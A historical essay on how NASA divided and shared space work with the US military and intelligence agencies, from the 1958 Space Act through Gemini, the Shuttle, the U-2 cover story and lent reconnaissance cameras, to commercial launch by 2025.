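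NASA gradually learned about Agena B anyway, and in December 1959 it canceled Vega as redundant. By then the government had wasted $16 million on the duplicate work, about a seventh of the money NASA had received from the Defense Department when the agency started. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put most of the blame on the Air Force for withholding information from NASA.

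The Air Force had some excuse for not telling NASA about Agena B in December 1958, when the project was still only under consideration, but much less by the following spring. Its officers had heard about Vega at the meeting, so they could see that the two projects overlapped, while NASA could not. Agena B's link with spy satellites may explain some of the secrecy. But the Air Force could have described the rocket stage without saying what it would carry, and the Space Act allowed NASA employees to hold security clearances.

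The Civilian-Military Liaison Committee was supposed to prevent such problems, but it had no power to inspect projects or demand answers. It could pass on only what its members' organizations shared, and the Air Force chose not to tell it about Agena B. NASA had the right to appeal to the president but could not use it in this case because it did not know about the project.

In some fields, informal contacts worked better than the liaison committee. Most of the space scientists who joined NASA in the fall of 1958 came from the military services' rocket and satellite programs and kept in touch with their former colleagues. They could usually find out what was going on with a telephone call, while the committee was too far from the daily work to be much help.

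### A board of people who could decide

NASA and the Defense Department replaced the committee with the Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board under an agreement of 13 September 1960. The board had already held its second meeting on 26 July.

The new board differed from the liaison committee mainly in who attended. Committee members did not need authority over the projects they discussed. NASA's deputy administrator and the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering chaired the board, and the agreement called for close contact between officials with "the authority and responsibility for decisions". The board as a whole could not give orders, but its members could act on what they had agreed in their own offices.

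The board also dealt more directly with engineering. It had panels on subjects such as piloted flight, spacecraft and launch vehicles, and the panel chairmen sat on the board. It had to meet at least every two months. Its duties went beyond exchanging information and included planning to avoid "undesirable duplication".

The board would have had a better chance of catching the Agena B problem. One of its chairmen, the director of defense research and engineering, supervised the Air Force's research and should have known about Agena B, while the other knew about Vega. But the board still relied on people being willing to speak, since it had no more power than the old committee to make anyone reveal a secret project. Day writes that its importance over the years depended on the issue and on who took part.

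The liaison committee legally existed until 27 July 1965, when *Reorganization Plan No. 4 of 1965* (1965), printed in the Statutes at Large, abolished it and transferred its functions to the president. Histories often say that it ended in 1960, and Day gives September of that year, but that is when it stopped mattering. Congress had created the committee by law, so an agreement between two agencies could not abolish it. President Lyndon Johnson explained in his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 4 of 1965* (1965) that laws creating such committees often fixed their membership and duties in such detail that nobody could adapt the committees or close them when they were no longer useful.

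### The scare of 1961

By the end of 1960 NASA had most of what it needed, but some people still doubted that it would stay independent. The Air Force still had larger ambitions. In April 1960 Schriever's old division finished a secret study of an underground military base on the Moon that would house 21 people and cost about $8.1 billion over ten years. The study left the choice of weapons for later but recommended treating the whole project as "a military expedition".

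In the same month General White, the Air Force chief of staff, sent two of his senior officers a memorandum about NASA. He expected the agency to be "closely associated, if not eventually combined with the military". He had heard that people at NASA thought the Air Force was becoming less cooperative, so he ordered his staff to be more helpful and to supply the experts NASA asked for, even at some risk to the Air Force's own programs.

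The memorandum leaked to Overton Brooks, a Louisiana Democrat who chaired the House space committee. Brooks took it to mean that White expected the military to take over NASA. Two events in early 1961 worried him further. A report by advisers to the new president, John F. Kennedy, seemed to limit NASA to scientific research and give the military the leading role in developing space systems. Then, on 6 March, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the Air Force responsibility for developing nearly all new military space projects. The directive dealt only with the armed services and did not mention NASA, but many observers thought that a stronger Air Force would seek civilian projects next. The Air Force's supporters were delighted, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Organizing for the Space Age* called the directive and the service's own reorganization "a huge step ahead".

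Brooks called hearings and wrote to Kennedy on 9 March. He had served 22 years on the House Armed Services Committee, so he was not hostile to the Pentagon, but he would not watch "the military tail undertake to wag the space dog". He pointed out that the Space Act made civilian control the rule and military control the exception. He asked what would happen to farmers if the military controlled weather satellites, or to broadcasters and shipping companies if it controlled communications and navigation. He also thought a peaceful image helped the country abroad, and that leaving space research to a single service would slow the research.

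In his letter, which *Exploring the Unknown* reprints, Brooks claimed that the Act ordered NASA to develop satellites for regular use as well as for research. But the words he quoted came from the Act's list of general objectives, and the Act was much less clear than he made it sound about who should run a working weather or communications service.

At the hearings White said that his memorandum had only told his staff to cooperate. Schriever supported him and took most of the blame, admitting that he had resisted sending Air Force people to NASA and that White had been expressing his displeasure. The text of the memorandum fits this explanation well. But Congress had reason to be suspicious, because White had written that the two programs might eventually combine, and the Air Force had hidden Agena B and was planning a Moon base.

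Kennedy wrote back on 23 March, the last day of the hearings, that it was "not now, nor has it ever been, my intention to subordinate" NASA's activities to those of the Defense Department. He said the armed services had legitimate missions in space, but that NASA should carry out scientific exploration, with and without astronauts, and apply space technology to peaceful uses.

Kennedy's letter gave NASA more than the Space Act or Eisenhower had. The August 1958 assignment covered a program that would end after a few successful flights, but Kennedy made human exploration in general a civilian mission. He also supported Brooks on practical uses, though he did not say who should decide when a satellite was useful to both NASA and the military. The letter could not bind Kennedy or later presidents. McNamara's directive stayed unchanged because giving the Air Force the military's share of space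 work did not require taking anything from NASA.

Brooks had also complained that the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which was supposed to advise the president on these questions, was not functioning. Kennedy responded to that complaint as well on 10 April. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1961), he told Congress that he wanted to make the Council active and useful, and asked it to change the law so that Vice President Lyndon Johnson could chair the Council in his place.

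## Did the division hold for astronauts and rockets?

On 25 May 1961, two months after his letter to Brooks, Kennedy assigned NASA to land people on the Moon. That month James Webb, NASA's administrator, and McNamara sent him a joint memorandum that listed science, civilian or commercial value, military need and national prestige as possible reasons for a space project. Day reads it as giving the big prestige projects to NASA and setting a strict standard for military projects, under which any without a clear military need should go to NASA or end. McNamara held the Air Force to this standard, but in late 1962 he also tried to take over a NASA spacecraft.

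### The dispute over Gemini

NASA needed the two-seat Gemini spacecraft to practice rendezvous, the meeting of two craft in orbit, before attempting a Moon landing. The Air Force already worked on the project as NASA's contractor for rockets and target vehicles, and in 1962 some of its planners wanted Gemini spacecraft of their own. Under a plan known as Blue Gemini, Air Force pilots would fly six missions to prepare for a military space station. *Challenge and Change*, a chapter in Barton Hacker and James Grimwood's 1977 history of Gemini, describes the Air Force as divided over the idea. General Curtis LeMay, by then chief of staff, feared that joining NASA's program would endanger Dyna-Soar. Other officers liked Gemini because Dyna-Soar would not fly for at least two years.

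NASA welcomed the interest because Gemini was short of money. Webb and his associate administrator, Robert Seamans, went to the Pentagon to offer the Air Force a larger part. They had come to see the deputy secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, but McNamara happened to be there and proposed merging the two efforts and moving the whole program to the Defense Department, which was much more than they wanted. The Space Review's *Spies and Shuttles*, a review of a 2015 book by the historian James David, reports that McNamara also made a broader proposal to run all human spaceflight in Earth orbit and leave NASA only the flights to the Moon. David calls this a "brazen power grab".

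W. Fred Boone, a retired admiral who had just joined NASA to handle relations with the Pentagon, collected the arguments against transferring Gemini. Changing managers would delay the Moon landing and might let the Soviet Union get there first. Congress already worried about military influence on NASA. Some foreign governments might expel NASA's tracking stations if the Pentagon took over the flights those stations supported.

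On 9 January 1963 McNamara and Gilpatric agreed to leave Gemini with NASA, but McNamara now wanted a joint board to manage it. His draft gave eight people the power to approve the program's plans and funding. Boone dismissed this as "rule by committee". In a letter of 16 January, which *Exploring the Unknown* reprints, Webb warned McNamara of "a public and Congressional storm of protest" that the government was violating the Space Act. Webb instead offered a board that would plan experiments and give advice.

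Willis Shapley of the Bureau of the Budget brought the two sides together over a weekend, and Webb and McNamara signed an agreement on 21 January. The new Gemini Program Planning Board had three members from each agency and no control over the project. The Defense Department would pay for changes it wanted for military purposes, but not for NASA's delays and overruns. NASA's chronology of the program calls this a major policy agreement, while *Challenge and Change* says it changed little in practice.

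Webb did make one concession he had wanted to avoid. Three days before signing, he told Seamans that he did not see how NASA could do its job if McNamara had a veto over a future space station. But under the final agreement, neither agency could start a major new program of human flight in Earth orbit without the other's consent.

Webb could refuse the rest because NASA needed Gemini for the Moon landing the president had publicly promised, while the Pentagon wanted it to find out whether military astronauts would be useful. The Air Force also did not support McNamara. Its leaders were as surprised by his proposal as NASA was, and thought a few flights of their own would cost far more than they were worth.

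The Space Act also helped Webb, but mostly because members of Congress would have objected to a breach of it. McNamara was not much impressed by the law. When a NASA official warned him in March 1963 that sharing Dyna-Soar might draw NASA into weapons development, contrary to the Act, he replied scornfully that he would change the law if necessary.

NASA kept control of the Gemini spacecraft but not of its rocket, the Air Force's Titan II missile. The missile shook lengthwise while its first-stage engines burned, a fault engineers called Pogo. On a test flight in January 1963 the shaking reached 0.6 times the force of gravity. NASA wanted no more than 0.25, because the astronauts were supposed to help fly the craft into orbit. The Air Force's missile office had met its own, looser standard, so it froze the design on 29 January. The Planning Board, which was supposed to deal with experiments,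 took up the problem. In May it recommended that the Defense Department pay to improve the rocket, but the missile's test schedule still came first.

### The Air Force looks for a reason to send people

The Air Force said Dyna-Soar could photograph the Soviet Union, drop up to two nuclear warheads on it from any direction, or destroy Soviet satellites. But uncrewed satellites could take photographs sooner and more cheaply, and the United States already had enough ways to deliver warheads. In March 1963 McNamara complained that the Air Force had worked out how the craft would fly but not what it would do in orbit.

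Dyna-Soar was also becoming a political problem. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963, the Kennedy administration did not want to show off a piloted space bomber. It also did not want a very public way of attacking Soviet reconnaissance satellites, since it relied heavily on American ones. In December 1963, Air Force officers made a last attempt to save the program by suggesting that the government cancel Gemini instead, although the Moon landing depended on Gemini. McNamara canceled Dyna-Soar on 10 December.

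He gave the Air Force a different project, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small space station for military crews who would travel in a Gemini spacecraft. NASA was studying a station of its own, and the two agencies had promised only a few months earlier to plan together. The *Agreement Between the Department of Defense and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, dated 17 August 1963, committed them to meeting all their foreseeable needs with a single project as far as practicable. McNamara signed in September but complained that NASA was about to spend $3.5 million on a station design before the military knew what it needed.

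The laboratory went ahead as an Air Force program, though people kept trying to combine the two efforts. According to a proposal that the NRO released in 2015, there was "little reason for two separate large programs". The proposal would have let NASA choose and pay for the unclassified scientific experiments aboard the laboratory. In 1966 the agencies set up a board to place experiments on each other's flights. They used the Space Act's purpose test, so basic science would normally fly with NASA and mainly military experiments with the Air Force. The board could ignore this rule to save time or money. The test was probably easier to apply to one experiment than to a whole spacecraft, which might carry dozens of experiments.

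When McNamara approved the laboratory, the Air Force wanted it mainly to find out whether people were useful in orbit. By 1968 the crew had a definite task, which was to operate a huge camera that could show details four inches across and report what they saw almost at once. CORONA's film could take more than a day to reach Washington, too slow for use in a battle.

The laboratory's main weakness was its cost, because the Vietnam War was straining the defense budget. It also competed for the NRO's money with a satellite that the CIA was developing to succeed CORONA. Having a crew also attracted attention, which was a problem for a spy mission. In 1968 Vice President Hubert Humphrey complained that the laboratory could not fly without "Walter Cronkite looking over your shoulder". Cronkite was the country's best-known television newsman. Richard Nixon's new administration canceled the laboratory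 in 1969.

Day concludes that the Air Force could not justify sending astronauts even to test whether they were useful. That describes Dyna-Soar fairly but slightly understates the case for the laboratory, which had a real intelligence mission by the end. The laboratory failed because satellites without crews could do most of the same work for less money and with less publicity. The civilian monopoly on American astronauts owed at least as much to better automatic cameras as to the Space Act. The Act's exception for defense would have allowed the Air Force to send a person into orbit if doing so had been worth the cost.

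### Two families of rockets

NASA and the Air Force also failed to agree on large rockets. In July 1961 Seamans proposed a joint study of what both agencies would need. By the time the report came out in September 1962, both had distanced themselves from it. NASA continued with its Saturn rockets, and the Air Force built the Titan III, which it later enlarged for heavy satellites.

The two agencies had technical reasons to work separately. NASA relied on liquid hydrogen to lift the very large loads needed for the Moon. McNamara told Vice President Johnson in May 1963 that this fuel probably had little military value because it was so hard to handle and store.

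In the same memorandum, McNamara estimated that $600 million to $675 million of NASA's proposed budget of about $5.7 billion, or roughly an eighth at most, was for work with direct or indirect value for military technology. He strongly disliked duplication and had every reason to look for it. If his estimate was even roughly right, the separate civilian program mostly paid for things the military did not want.

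### What the Air Force asked of the Shuttle

The Space Shuttle reversed this separation. In 1969 NASA wanted a reusable vehicle that would make space travel much cheaper, and by early 1970 its leaders knew they would probably need the Pentagon's support to get White House approval. In February 1970 they signed an agreement with Seamans, a former NASA official who was now secretary of the Air Force. NASA would manage the Shuttle, and a committee with four members each from NASA and the Air Force would make sure it suited both. The agreement described the project as "generally unclassified".

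NASA first proposed a Shuttle cargo bay 14 feet wide and 45 feet long, which it might enlarge later. The Air Force insisted from the start on 15 by 60 feet, to fit its largest satellite, the successor to CORONA, with some room for growth. It forecast 149 military payloads for the years 1981 to 1990 and said that 71 of them would not fit in the smaller bay. Those 71 would have to fly on Titan III rockets, so the government would pay for two launch systems and the Shuttle would lose much of its economic justification. A wider bay would also avoid the expense of folding satellites to fit inside narrow rockets.

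The Air Force's second requirement was that the Shuttle be able to return to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California after a single orbit, either in an emergency or at the end of a very short mission. Reconnaissance satellites usually fly over the poles, so that the Earth turns beneath them and they eventually pass over every country. A rocket cannot safely reach such an orbit from Florida because it would cross inhabited land, so the Air Force launched southward over the Pacific from Vandenberg.

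A low orbit takes about 90 minutes, and in that time the Earth turns about 22.5 degrees to the east. At Vandenberg's latitude, a degree of longitude is about 49 nautical miles wide, so the runway would move about 1,100 nautical miles (22.5 × 49) away from the Shuttle's path. The Shuttle would have to glide that far sideways to reach it, an ability engineers call cross-range. Small, straight wings could not provide enough cross-range, so the Shuttle needed large triangular ones and more heat protection, which added weight.

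Landing somewhere else would have reduced the requirement, but a second landing site would have needed its own equipment, and someone would have had to fly the Shuttle back to California. Day adds that the Air Force wanted to avoid an emergency landing in the Soviet Union with a highly classified satellite aboard.

NASA accepted both requirements. David (2015), in *NASA's Secret Relationships*, writes that they made the Shuttle larger and more capable than NASA needed, and that NASA agreed to keep the Pentagon's support. He is clearly right about the wings. The cargo bay is a less clear case because, according to a Department of Defense and NASA summary of the committee's first year, NASA's own studies also found the larger vehicle cheaper overall. NASA struggled to get enough money each year to develop it.

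### Who promised what

NASA's calculations worked only if almost every American satellite used the Shuttle, because the program had high fixed costs to spread over its flights. NASA at first planned 60 flights a year. The Pentagon was slow to promise its share. On 7 August 1974 William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that the military expected to launch "essentially all" of its payloads on the Shuttle and to phase out its other rockets. (Day dates the letter to 1976.) Clements required the Shuttle to demonstrate its capabilities and low operating cost first.

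The condition gradually weakened. An agreement that took effect in January 1977 called the Shuttle the military's "primary" vehicle, not its only one, but keeping older rockets in production would be expensive. Hans Mark, who became director of the NRO that year and strongly supported the Shuttle, stopped requiring important satellites to fit both the Shuttle and the older rockets. In 1978 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Jimmy Carter that the military's backup rockets would be gone by 1985. The Shuttle made its first orbital flight in 1981, and later that year President Ronald Reagan ordered all government payloads onto it, over the objections of uniformed Air Force officers.

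The two agencies also argued over money. NASA paid most of the development cost, while the Air Force built a launch site at Vandenberg and a rocket stage to carry satellites to higher orbits. Both agencies said in 1976 that the country needed five Shuttles, but neither had budgeted for the last two. The Pentagon consistently refused to buy any, but in 1980 Brown persuaded Carter to move another $1 billion from the Air Force's budget to the troubled program.

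### Secret flights on a civilian spacecraft

The Shuttle flew two dedicated classified missions before 1986 and eight more from 1988 to 1992. David considers the program NASA's deepest cooperation with the defense and intelligence agencies. NASA gave military missions priority over its own, used a secure command and control system for them, and withheld information about them from the public.

The Pentagon initially wanted to bar reporters from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida when it launched its payloads. According to The Space Review, it later let them attend but gave out little information.

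This secrecy was legal, because the Space Act had always exempted classified information from NASA's duty to publish. But in the 1960s NASA had treated its astronauts' flights as the most visible proof that the American program was open. Now it was using the spacecraft from its civilian flights for missions whose purpose it would not disclose. This was the clearest breach of the civilian-military division in human spaceflight, and NASA had invited it by seeking the Pentagon as a customer.

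### Warnings before Challenger

By the early 1980s Air Force generals were worried about relying on the Shuttle. In August 1982 General Robert Marsh, who oversaw the service's part in the program, warned the chief of staff that each military flight would cost about $300 million by the end of the decade. That figure included launch sites, control centers and other expenses that NASA's fee did not cover. His staff put the average cost of a flight, without development costs, at about $219 million for the Shuttle and $179 million for the Titan in 1984 dollars.

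In March 1983 Lieutenant General Richard Henry, who commanded the Air Force's Space Division, said part of the difference arose because the Shuttle always carried a crew, even though sending a satellite to a high orbit did not require one. He put the cost of such a launch at $165 million on the Shuttle and $90 million to $125 million on updated Titan or Atlas rockets. He expected about 20 Shuttle flights a year, a third of the original plan, and warned that if four Shuttles had problems like those that had recently delayed the new Challenger, the resulting backlog of satellites could take years to clear. The Air Force was due to close the Titan production line that spring.

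The Shuttle could also lift less than planned. It was supposed to carry 32,000 pounds into polar orbit from Vandenberg, but government auditors reported in 1981 that it fell 8,000 pounds short. It could not carry any of the reconnaissance satellites it was meant to launch from there.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved a policy in January 1984 that called for another rocket to complement the Shuttle. NASA's leaders fought it because they saw that the Pentagon was losing faith in the Shuttle. In February 1985 Reagan let the military buy ten large rockets, later named Titan IV, but kept the Shuttle as the main launcher for both military and civilian programs. The new rockets would not be ready until 1988.

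### After Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Shuttle did not fly again for almost three years, and satellites that only it could launch sat in clean rooms around the country. The Pentagon had few other rockets and had let most of the factories stop making them. Several of the remaining rockets failed at about the same time, destroying valuable reconnaissance satellites. Day writes that for several years the United States had only one reconnaissance satellite in orbit.

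NASA then canceled improvements to the Shuttle's engines and other systems for safety reasons. The shortfall at Vandenberg doubled to 16,000 pounds, and the Air Force mothballed its launch site there. No Shuttle ever launched from California. NASA had given the Shuttle large wings mainly so that it could return to Vandenberg after one orbit, but it never had to do so.

In December 1986 Reagan ordered the government to use a mix of launchers. The Pentagon bought more Titan IVs and two new types of medium-sized rocket, and after 1992 it stopped launching satellites on the Shuttle. Air Force officers remembered the experience for much longer. Many had been colonels when their civilian superiors committed the service to the Shuttle, and were generals by the time the costs and delays came. Day says this made them resist further joint projects with NASA.

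### Duplication or dependence?

McNamara's complaint about duplication was reasonable, because sharing a rocket spreads its fixed costs over more flights. The case for the Shuttle used the same reasoning, which was sound as long as the expected flights took place.

NASA wanted the Shuttle to send people into space, but the military mostly wanted it to deliver satellites on time. Combining these needs left NASA with a larger vehicle that was harder to develop, and the military with a crew it did not need. NASA also changed the design without consulting the Air Force, which often found out afterward. When the Shuttle stopped flying, both agencies' payloads were grounded.

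Separate programs would not have prevented the whole crisis, because military rockets were failing too. The lasting damage came from closing production lines and designing satellites that could fly on only one vehicle. The government could have shared the Shuttle and kept a second launcher in production, as Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, had recommended in 1973. That would have cost more every year, so officials kept deciding against it. After 1986 they paid for a second launcher anyway, and in the meantime the government lost several years of reliable access to orbit.

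### Buying launches from the same companies

By 2025 NASA and the military were sharing rockets again, but neither depended on the other to build or operate them because both bought launches from private companies. In April 2025 the Space Force, which Congress had created as a separate military service in December 2019, chose SpaceX, United Launch Alliance (a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin) and Blue Origin for its most demanding launches over the next several years. NASA also buys launches from all three, and SpaceX carries its astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA still has a large rocket of its own, the Space Launch System, for sending crews toward the Moon.

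The Space Force has no astronaut program, but its officers can join NASA's, as the Space Act has always allowed. One of them, Nick Hague, returned from the space station in March 2025. The Space Force operates the X-37B, a small winged spacecraft that spends months in orbit on largely secret missions and lands on a runway. It resembles Dyna-Soar in many ways but carries no crew.

Private launch has made sharing rockets cheaper, because commercial customers help pay for the factories and each agency can order only what it needs. Depending on one vehicle is still a risk. SpaceX's Falcon 9 carries far more American payloads than any other rocket, and a failure in July 2024 grounded it for about two weeks. A longer grounding would again delay both NASA and the military, although they now have other companies to turn to.

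## What secret work did NASA share with the military and the intelligence agencies?

NASA also worked secretly with the military and the CIA. James David, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, noticed the first declassified records of this work around 2000 and spent about fifteen years collecting more. In April 2015 he published 51 of them through the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The records describe false stories that NASA told for the CIA, spy cameras that it sent to the Moon, and engineers who helped the CIA study Soviet rockets.

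### The weather plane

The U-2 was a Lockheed aircraft that the CIA flew over the Soviet Union at about 70,000 feet to photograph bomber bases, missile ranges and nuclear plants. Eisenhower insisted on a civilian operation because he thought that sending uniformed pilots over Russia would legally be an act of war. The CIA still had to explain why such an odd-looking plane was at foreign airfields. In February 1956 Bissell decided to say that NACA was using it for weather research. The agency's own history, *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998), lists the officials whose approval he needed. Most were in the Air Force, but one was Hugh Dryden, the director of NACA.

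The weather was an awkward cover story at the time because the Air Force had just used it for Genetrix, a project that floated camera balloons across the Soviet Union. The Soviet government collected fallen cameras and showed them to the world's press in Moscow, and Eisenhower stopped the balloon flights that month.

Dryden met the CIA and the Air Force's weather service in March to work on the cover story. On 7 May 1956 NACA announced that the weather service would fly a new Lockheed plane at up to 55,000 feet to study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays. The plane, the U-2, could actually reach 72,000 feet. Some of the weather research was real, which made the story easier to believe. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told senators in 1960 that U-2s had photographed the eye of a typhoon from several miles above it (*Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*,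 1960).

In June 1956 Killian and Land suggested that if a U-2 came down in hostile territory, the government should admit to the flights and say that they guarded against surprise attack. Bissell's staff put the idea aside and never returned to it. They planned to keep to the weather story even if the Soviet Union captured a pilot.

NASA inherited the arrangement along with NACA's staff in October 1958. Dryden became NASA's deputy administrator, and he and a few colleagues maintained the cover story.

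On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, about 1,200 miles inside the country. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted out and was captured. CIA officers assumed that nobody could survive a crash from that height, so they kept the weather story and adjusted the details.

NASA was involved from the first day. According to a CIA chronology filed with Dulles's testimony, NASA's press officer, Walter Bonney, was in the CIA's control center on 1 May while officials discussed what to announce, so he almost certainly didn't believe the weather story. On 3 May NASA announced that a weather plane was missing on a flight inside Turkey and that its pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. If the Soviet Union produced wreckage, NASA could claim that the pilot had passed out and drifted across the border.

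The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced on 5 May that his forces had shot down a spy plane, but did not mention the pilot. Eisenhower's advisers agreed that day to let the State Department handle all publicity. But soon afterward the president's press secretary told reporters that the facts would come from both NASA and the State Department, and suggested that Bonney hold a press conference. Bonney answered questions from a brief prepared by the CIA. When he said that the U-2s were grounded for equipment checks, the U-2 unit in Turkey received orders to stop flying and to give the same reason if asked. In a press release that day, NASA (1960) again described the lost plane's mission as weather research.

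On 6 May reporters saw a U-2 with NASA markings at Edwards Air Force Base in California. NASA (2009) admits in a photo caption that the plane's serial number was fictitious and that the hurried paint job was part of the cover-up. The next day Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had admitted to spying. He later wrote that he had held back the news to confuse the American government, which would keep telling its story while it thought the pilot was dead. On 11 May Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight. Five days later a summit in Paris broke down after Khrushchev demanded an apology and Eisenhower refused.

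### What the story cost NASA

Glennan, NASA's administrator, could not discuss the U-2 affair fully even in his diary, which NASA later published. On 12 May he described the agency as a bit "clobbered" and himself as somewhat relaxed. He first wrote that "the real crime was getting caught", but then had second thoughts, because the United States had always claimed to deal honestly with other nations and had now denied the flights and confirmed them within days. By 17 May he wondered whether the Soviet Union could have justified launching missiles in response to a U-2.

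Practical damage is harder to find. Glennan had been preparing an offer of joint work on weather satellites for Eisenhower to make to Khrushchev. He shelved it on 9 May, two days after Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot. The timing suggests a connection, but John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had already objected to the plan on 4 May, before Khrushchev said anything in public. Glennan also looked into a report that Mexico was worried about its agreement to host a NASA tracking station, and concluded that a newspaper reporter had wanted a spectacular story. In the Senate, Lyndon Johnson did not hold the affair against the agency. On 19 May he spoke in favor of restoring all the money that the House had cut from NASA's budget.

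The affair damaged NASA's credibility, though nobody could measure by how much. The agency took the matter seriously enough to gather American press reaction from around the country in a 229-page file, *Editorial Collection Re* (1960). The cover story had worked for four years because NACA and then NASA had a reputation for honest research. A foreign government that read about the affair had good reason to wonder what else NASA might be hiding behind its scientific projects.

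At the end of May NASA was willing to remain part of the cover story for a while, although Glennan thought it should "disengage from the U-2 program as rapidly as possible". NASA withdrew that summer. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, it was worried about its reputation and hoped for international cooperation in space.

NASA stopped speaking for the CIA in public, but its officials kept advising in private. In June 1962 Dryden met the CIA to discuss a cover story for the A-12, the spy plane meant to succeed the U-2. In 1963 the intelligence agencies set up a committee to improve how they prepared such stories, and Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, served as a consultant. David found that the committee still existed in the early 1970s. Its records remain closed, so nobody outside the government knows what it did or how long NASA took part.

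### A scientific label for CORONA

The Air Force had its own scientific cover story for the CORONA spy satellites, which it launched under the name Discoverer. Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, calls Discoverer an "alleged scientific satellite program". In August 1960, three months after the U-2 affair, one Discoverer flight returned more pictures of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had taken in four years.

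The Discoverer cover story put NASA's reputation at less risk than the U-2 weather story had, because NASA did not have to vouch for it. The Discoverer story was also safer because a satellite had no pilot who could confess.

Some people close to the program doubted that disguising it was the best way to protect it. Richard Leghorn, whose company built CORONA's camera, argued in April 1959 that secrecy made satellite photography look like espionage, which he considered the worst possible way to present it to other countries. An intelligence estimate of August 1960, however, predicted that an open admission would force the Soviet Union to react.

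The Kennedy administration chose more secrecy. In March 1962 the Defense Department ordered its officials to protect the details of every military space program, because hiding only the sensitive ones would have drawn attention to them. After that, military launches no longer needed a scientific explanation, and the Discoverer name went out of use at about the same time. The Air Force had stopped presenting its spy satellites as science, which probably helped NASA. The government did not admit that it had reconnaissance satellites until 1978.

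### Spy cameras for the Moon

NASA needed detailed photographs of the Moon to find safe landing sites for the Apollo astronauts, and the NRO had the best cameras for photographing the ground from orbit. NASA officials began asking about them in 1961. They eventually chose the E-1, which Kodak had built for the Samos reconnaissance satellite. It developed its film in orbit, scanned the pictures and sent them to the ground by radio. This suited a lunar probe much better than CORONA's method of dropping film to Earth in a capsule. The E-1 had flown several times, but the government had canceled that version of Samos at the end of 1961, so the design was available.

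Secrecy was difficult because NASA wanted to use a secret camera on a public spacecraft. On 28 August 1963, NASA and the Defense Department signed an agreement, which also covered the CIA, on how NASA could acquire reconnaissance cameras for use at the Moon. NASA would deal with the manufacturers through separate open and secret contracts. A security annex set the level of secrecy for about 40 kinds of information. David dates the annex to shortly after the agreement, but NRO's *Alternative Operational/Information Plans for an Earth-Orbiting Test of the UPWARD Camera*, a 1967 planning paper, dates it to 24 March 1964.

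The intelligence agencies soon doubted that NASA could keep the open and secret contracts apart. In 1964 the two sides changed the procedure so that the NRO would supply the hardware to NASA as classified government equipment. Parts of the 1963 agreement are still secret. The Black Vault's *DoD/CIA-NASA Agreement on NASA Reconnaissance Programs, 28 August 1963* (2021) shows two releases of it side by side. The website had requested a new review, hoping for a fuller text, but received a copy with more blacked out than before.

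NASA invited bids for its Lunar Orbiter probes within days of the agreement, and Kodak got the NRO's permission to join Boeing's bid. According to the NRO's account, reprinted in Moonviews' *Lunar Orbiter's Classified Heritage*, Kodak fitted the E-1 camera with an 80-millimeter lens and a 24-inch telephoto lens. Both pointed at the same part of the moon's surface from a planned height of about 30 miles. A sensor tracked the spacecraft's speed relative to its height and adjusted the camera to keep the motion from blurring the pictures.

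Boeing's bid was the most expensive of the five. The other four relied on liquid developer, which was hard to contain in a vacuum, on fast film that solar radiation could spoil, and on single-lens cameras that still needed development. NASA chose Boeing in December 1963. According to the NRO's account, the judges may or may not have known about the camera's connection with the NRO, but they must have known it came from an Air Force reconnaissance program.

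All five Lunar Orbiters, launched between August 1966 and August 1967, succeeded. The first three took the pictures NASA needed to choose landing sites, so the last two could map almost the whole Moon. NASA got a camera that was largely ready to use, and the military gave up very little because it had already abandoned the kind of satellite that used it.

NASA also had a secret backup plan, UPWARD, in case the Lunar Orbiters failed. Under an April 1964 agreement, astronauts orbiting the Moon would have operated the camera from Gambit, a newer spy satellite that photographed small areas in much finer detail than CORONA. The agreement was unclassified and referred to a "Manned Lunar Mapping and Survey Program", but its annexes are still secret.

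Once the Lunar Orbiters had taken the pictures of the Moon that NASA needed, the agency briefly considered using the UPWARD cameras to study the Earth instead. In February 1967 a joint committee of NASA and the Defense Department asked for detailed plans for handling the data and pictures from test flights in Earth orbit. This was much more delicate than photographing the Moon, because a civilian spacecraft would have pointed one of the country's best spy cameras at the ground, possibly at other countries. NASA canceled the project that summer.

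Apollo astronauts did take other reconnaissance cameras to the Moon. Apollo 13 and 14 carried a modified Air Force aircraft camera. The last three missions, Apollo 15 to 17, carried a panoramic camera adapted from one on the U-2 and a mapping camera adapted from one on CORONA. David could not establish whether NASA obtained them under the agreements of 1963 and 1964.

The Hubble Space Telescope benefited too. The Space Review reports that Perkin-Elmer, which built its optical system, used government-owned equipment that had probably served an earlier spy satellite. NASA turned down the Defense Department's offer to help test Hubble's mirrors. The tests would have revealed the flaw in the main mirror that blurred the telescope's first pictures. David wants to find out whether NASA could have built Hubble without the intelligence agencies' help, but the records that would answer the question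 are still highly classified.

Unlike the transfer of the E-1 camera, the NRO's 2012 gift of two unused telescope systems to NASA was public. The systems had mirrors 2.4 meters across, the same size as Hubble's, and were probably left over from a reconnaissance program. NASA chose one for a space observatory it later named the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope.

### Engineers for the CIA

On 10 September 1958, before NASA opened, the CIA's acting director offered Glennan intelligence on the Soviet space program. In December NASA received ten of the government's official estimates of Soviet missile and space work. NASA could not get this information anywhere else, because the Soviet Union kept most of its program secret.

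Lana Obradovic of the University of Nebraska–Omaha, reviewing David's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, notes that the estimates showed no Soviet lunar landing program able to compete with Apollo. This did not help NASA when it asked the White House for more money.

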